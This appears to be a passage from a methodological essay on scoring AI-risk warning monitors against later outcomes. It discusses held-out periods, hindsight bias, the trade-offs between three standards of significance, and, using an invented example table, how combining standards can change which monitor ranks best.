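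A held-out period protects against rules that merely fit the past. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI systems for financial markets, warns that a model can look strong when researchers split their data at random and much weaker when they test it on a later period. But holding out a period leaves fewer cases for the test. With 7 of 10 outcomes flagged, the interval for sensitivity was already wide, at 35% to 93%. If the scorer holds out half of the outcomes and the monitor flagged 4 of those 5, the interval is 28% to over 99%. There also needs to be a gap between the period used to set the rules and the one used to test them. With a 24-month time limit, an alert from December 2022 isn't settled until December 2024, so a scorer who used it to set the rules could test them only on alerts issued after that.

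The cleanest test is to save today's alerts and score them in 2028, so that no one can accuse the scorer of having known the outcomes when the test began. Paleka and colleagues also regard this as the ideal way to test forecasters, but the outcomes can take months or years to arrive. For a monitor that already has several years of alerts, it seems sensible to score those now and save new ones to score later.

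### Comparing the three standards

The standards for deciding which outcomes were significant have different weaknesses.

| | Official action | Major incidents | Benchmark jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for hindsight | Moderate: the acts are on record, but the scorer chooses which count | High: someone has to judge severity afterwards | Low if the trend and threshold are fixed beforehand |
| Delay | From two weeks for a letter to seven years for a law | Days if public, months if a company must search its records | About 6 to 20 months for the 2024 acceleration |
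| Number of cases | Few, and several may stem from one event | Few serious ones, many small ones | Very few |
| Ease of manipulation | Lobbying can change what the law covers | Companies can keep near misses quiet | Companies can train models for the tests |
| Incorporation bias | High if officials use the monitor | High if monitor and scorer both rely on the press | Complete if the tracker supplies the benchmark |

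Benchmark jumps are the best standard for avoiding hindsight bias, because a computer can apply a rule written in advance. They lose this advantage if the scorer picks the trend or the threshold after seeing the benchmark scores. They also provide little information about harm, so they suit capability trackers and hardly anyone else.

Lawsuits and judgments can bring hindsight into a standard based on official action, even though such a standard looks objective. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants were deciding a negligence case, much like a court deciding whether an AI company should have foreseen an accident. A scorer can use a judgment as evidence of what happened and how much harm it did. The court's view that the danger was foreseeable is much weaker evidence that a monitor should have flagged it, because the judge or jury knew the outcome.

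Major incidents leave the most room for hindsight bias, but they are closest to what most monitors are meant to warn about. They are therefore the best main standard for incident databases and government warning systems, provided raters judge severity from written criteria. Official action is a better standard for slow harms and for monitors meant to predict regulation.

### Whether to combine them

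Combining the standards has some appeal because each misses things the others catch. Official action can reveal a slow harm, and a benchmark jump can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Agreement between standards is also reassuring. If each wrongly marks 10% of insignificant themes as significant, and their errors are independent, any two will both be wrong about only 1% of those themes.

The errors often aren't independent, though. A scorer who counted the Hugging Face breach under both major incidents and official action would be counting one event twice. The scorer also has to decide how to combine the standards, with the results already in view. The invented example below shows the sensitivity of three monitors under five rules. Each monitor flagged 20 of 60 themes.

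| What counts as significant | Themes | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official action | 10 | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Major incident | 10 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Benchmark jump | 10 | 20% | 30% | 80% |
| Any of the three | 24 | 42% | 38% | 46% |
| At least two of the three | 5 | 60% | 100% | 20% |

Monitor A ranks first, second or third depending on which single standard the scorer uses. The two combined rules rank the monitors in opposite orders. Monitor C ranks first when meeting any one standard is enough, because benchmark jumps rarely overlap with the other outcomes and therefore make up a large part of the combined list. Monitor B ranks first when two standards have to agree, but only five themes meet that rule. Anyone who chose the rule after seeing this table could declare any of the three monitors the best.

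Some of these differences would be due to chance, since a lead of 7 to 5 on ten themes is weak evidence. But the changes in rank mostly reflect the monitors' different strengths, which a single combined score would hide. It seems better to choose one main standard in advance, based on the monitor's purpose, and publish the results under the other two beside it. Requiring two standards to agree is a useful extra check on a long list of themes, as long as the scorer counts outcomes that stem from the same event only once.
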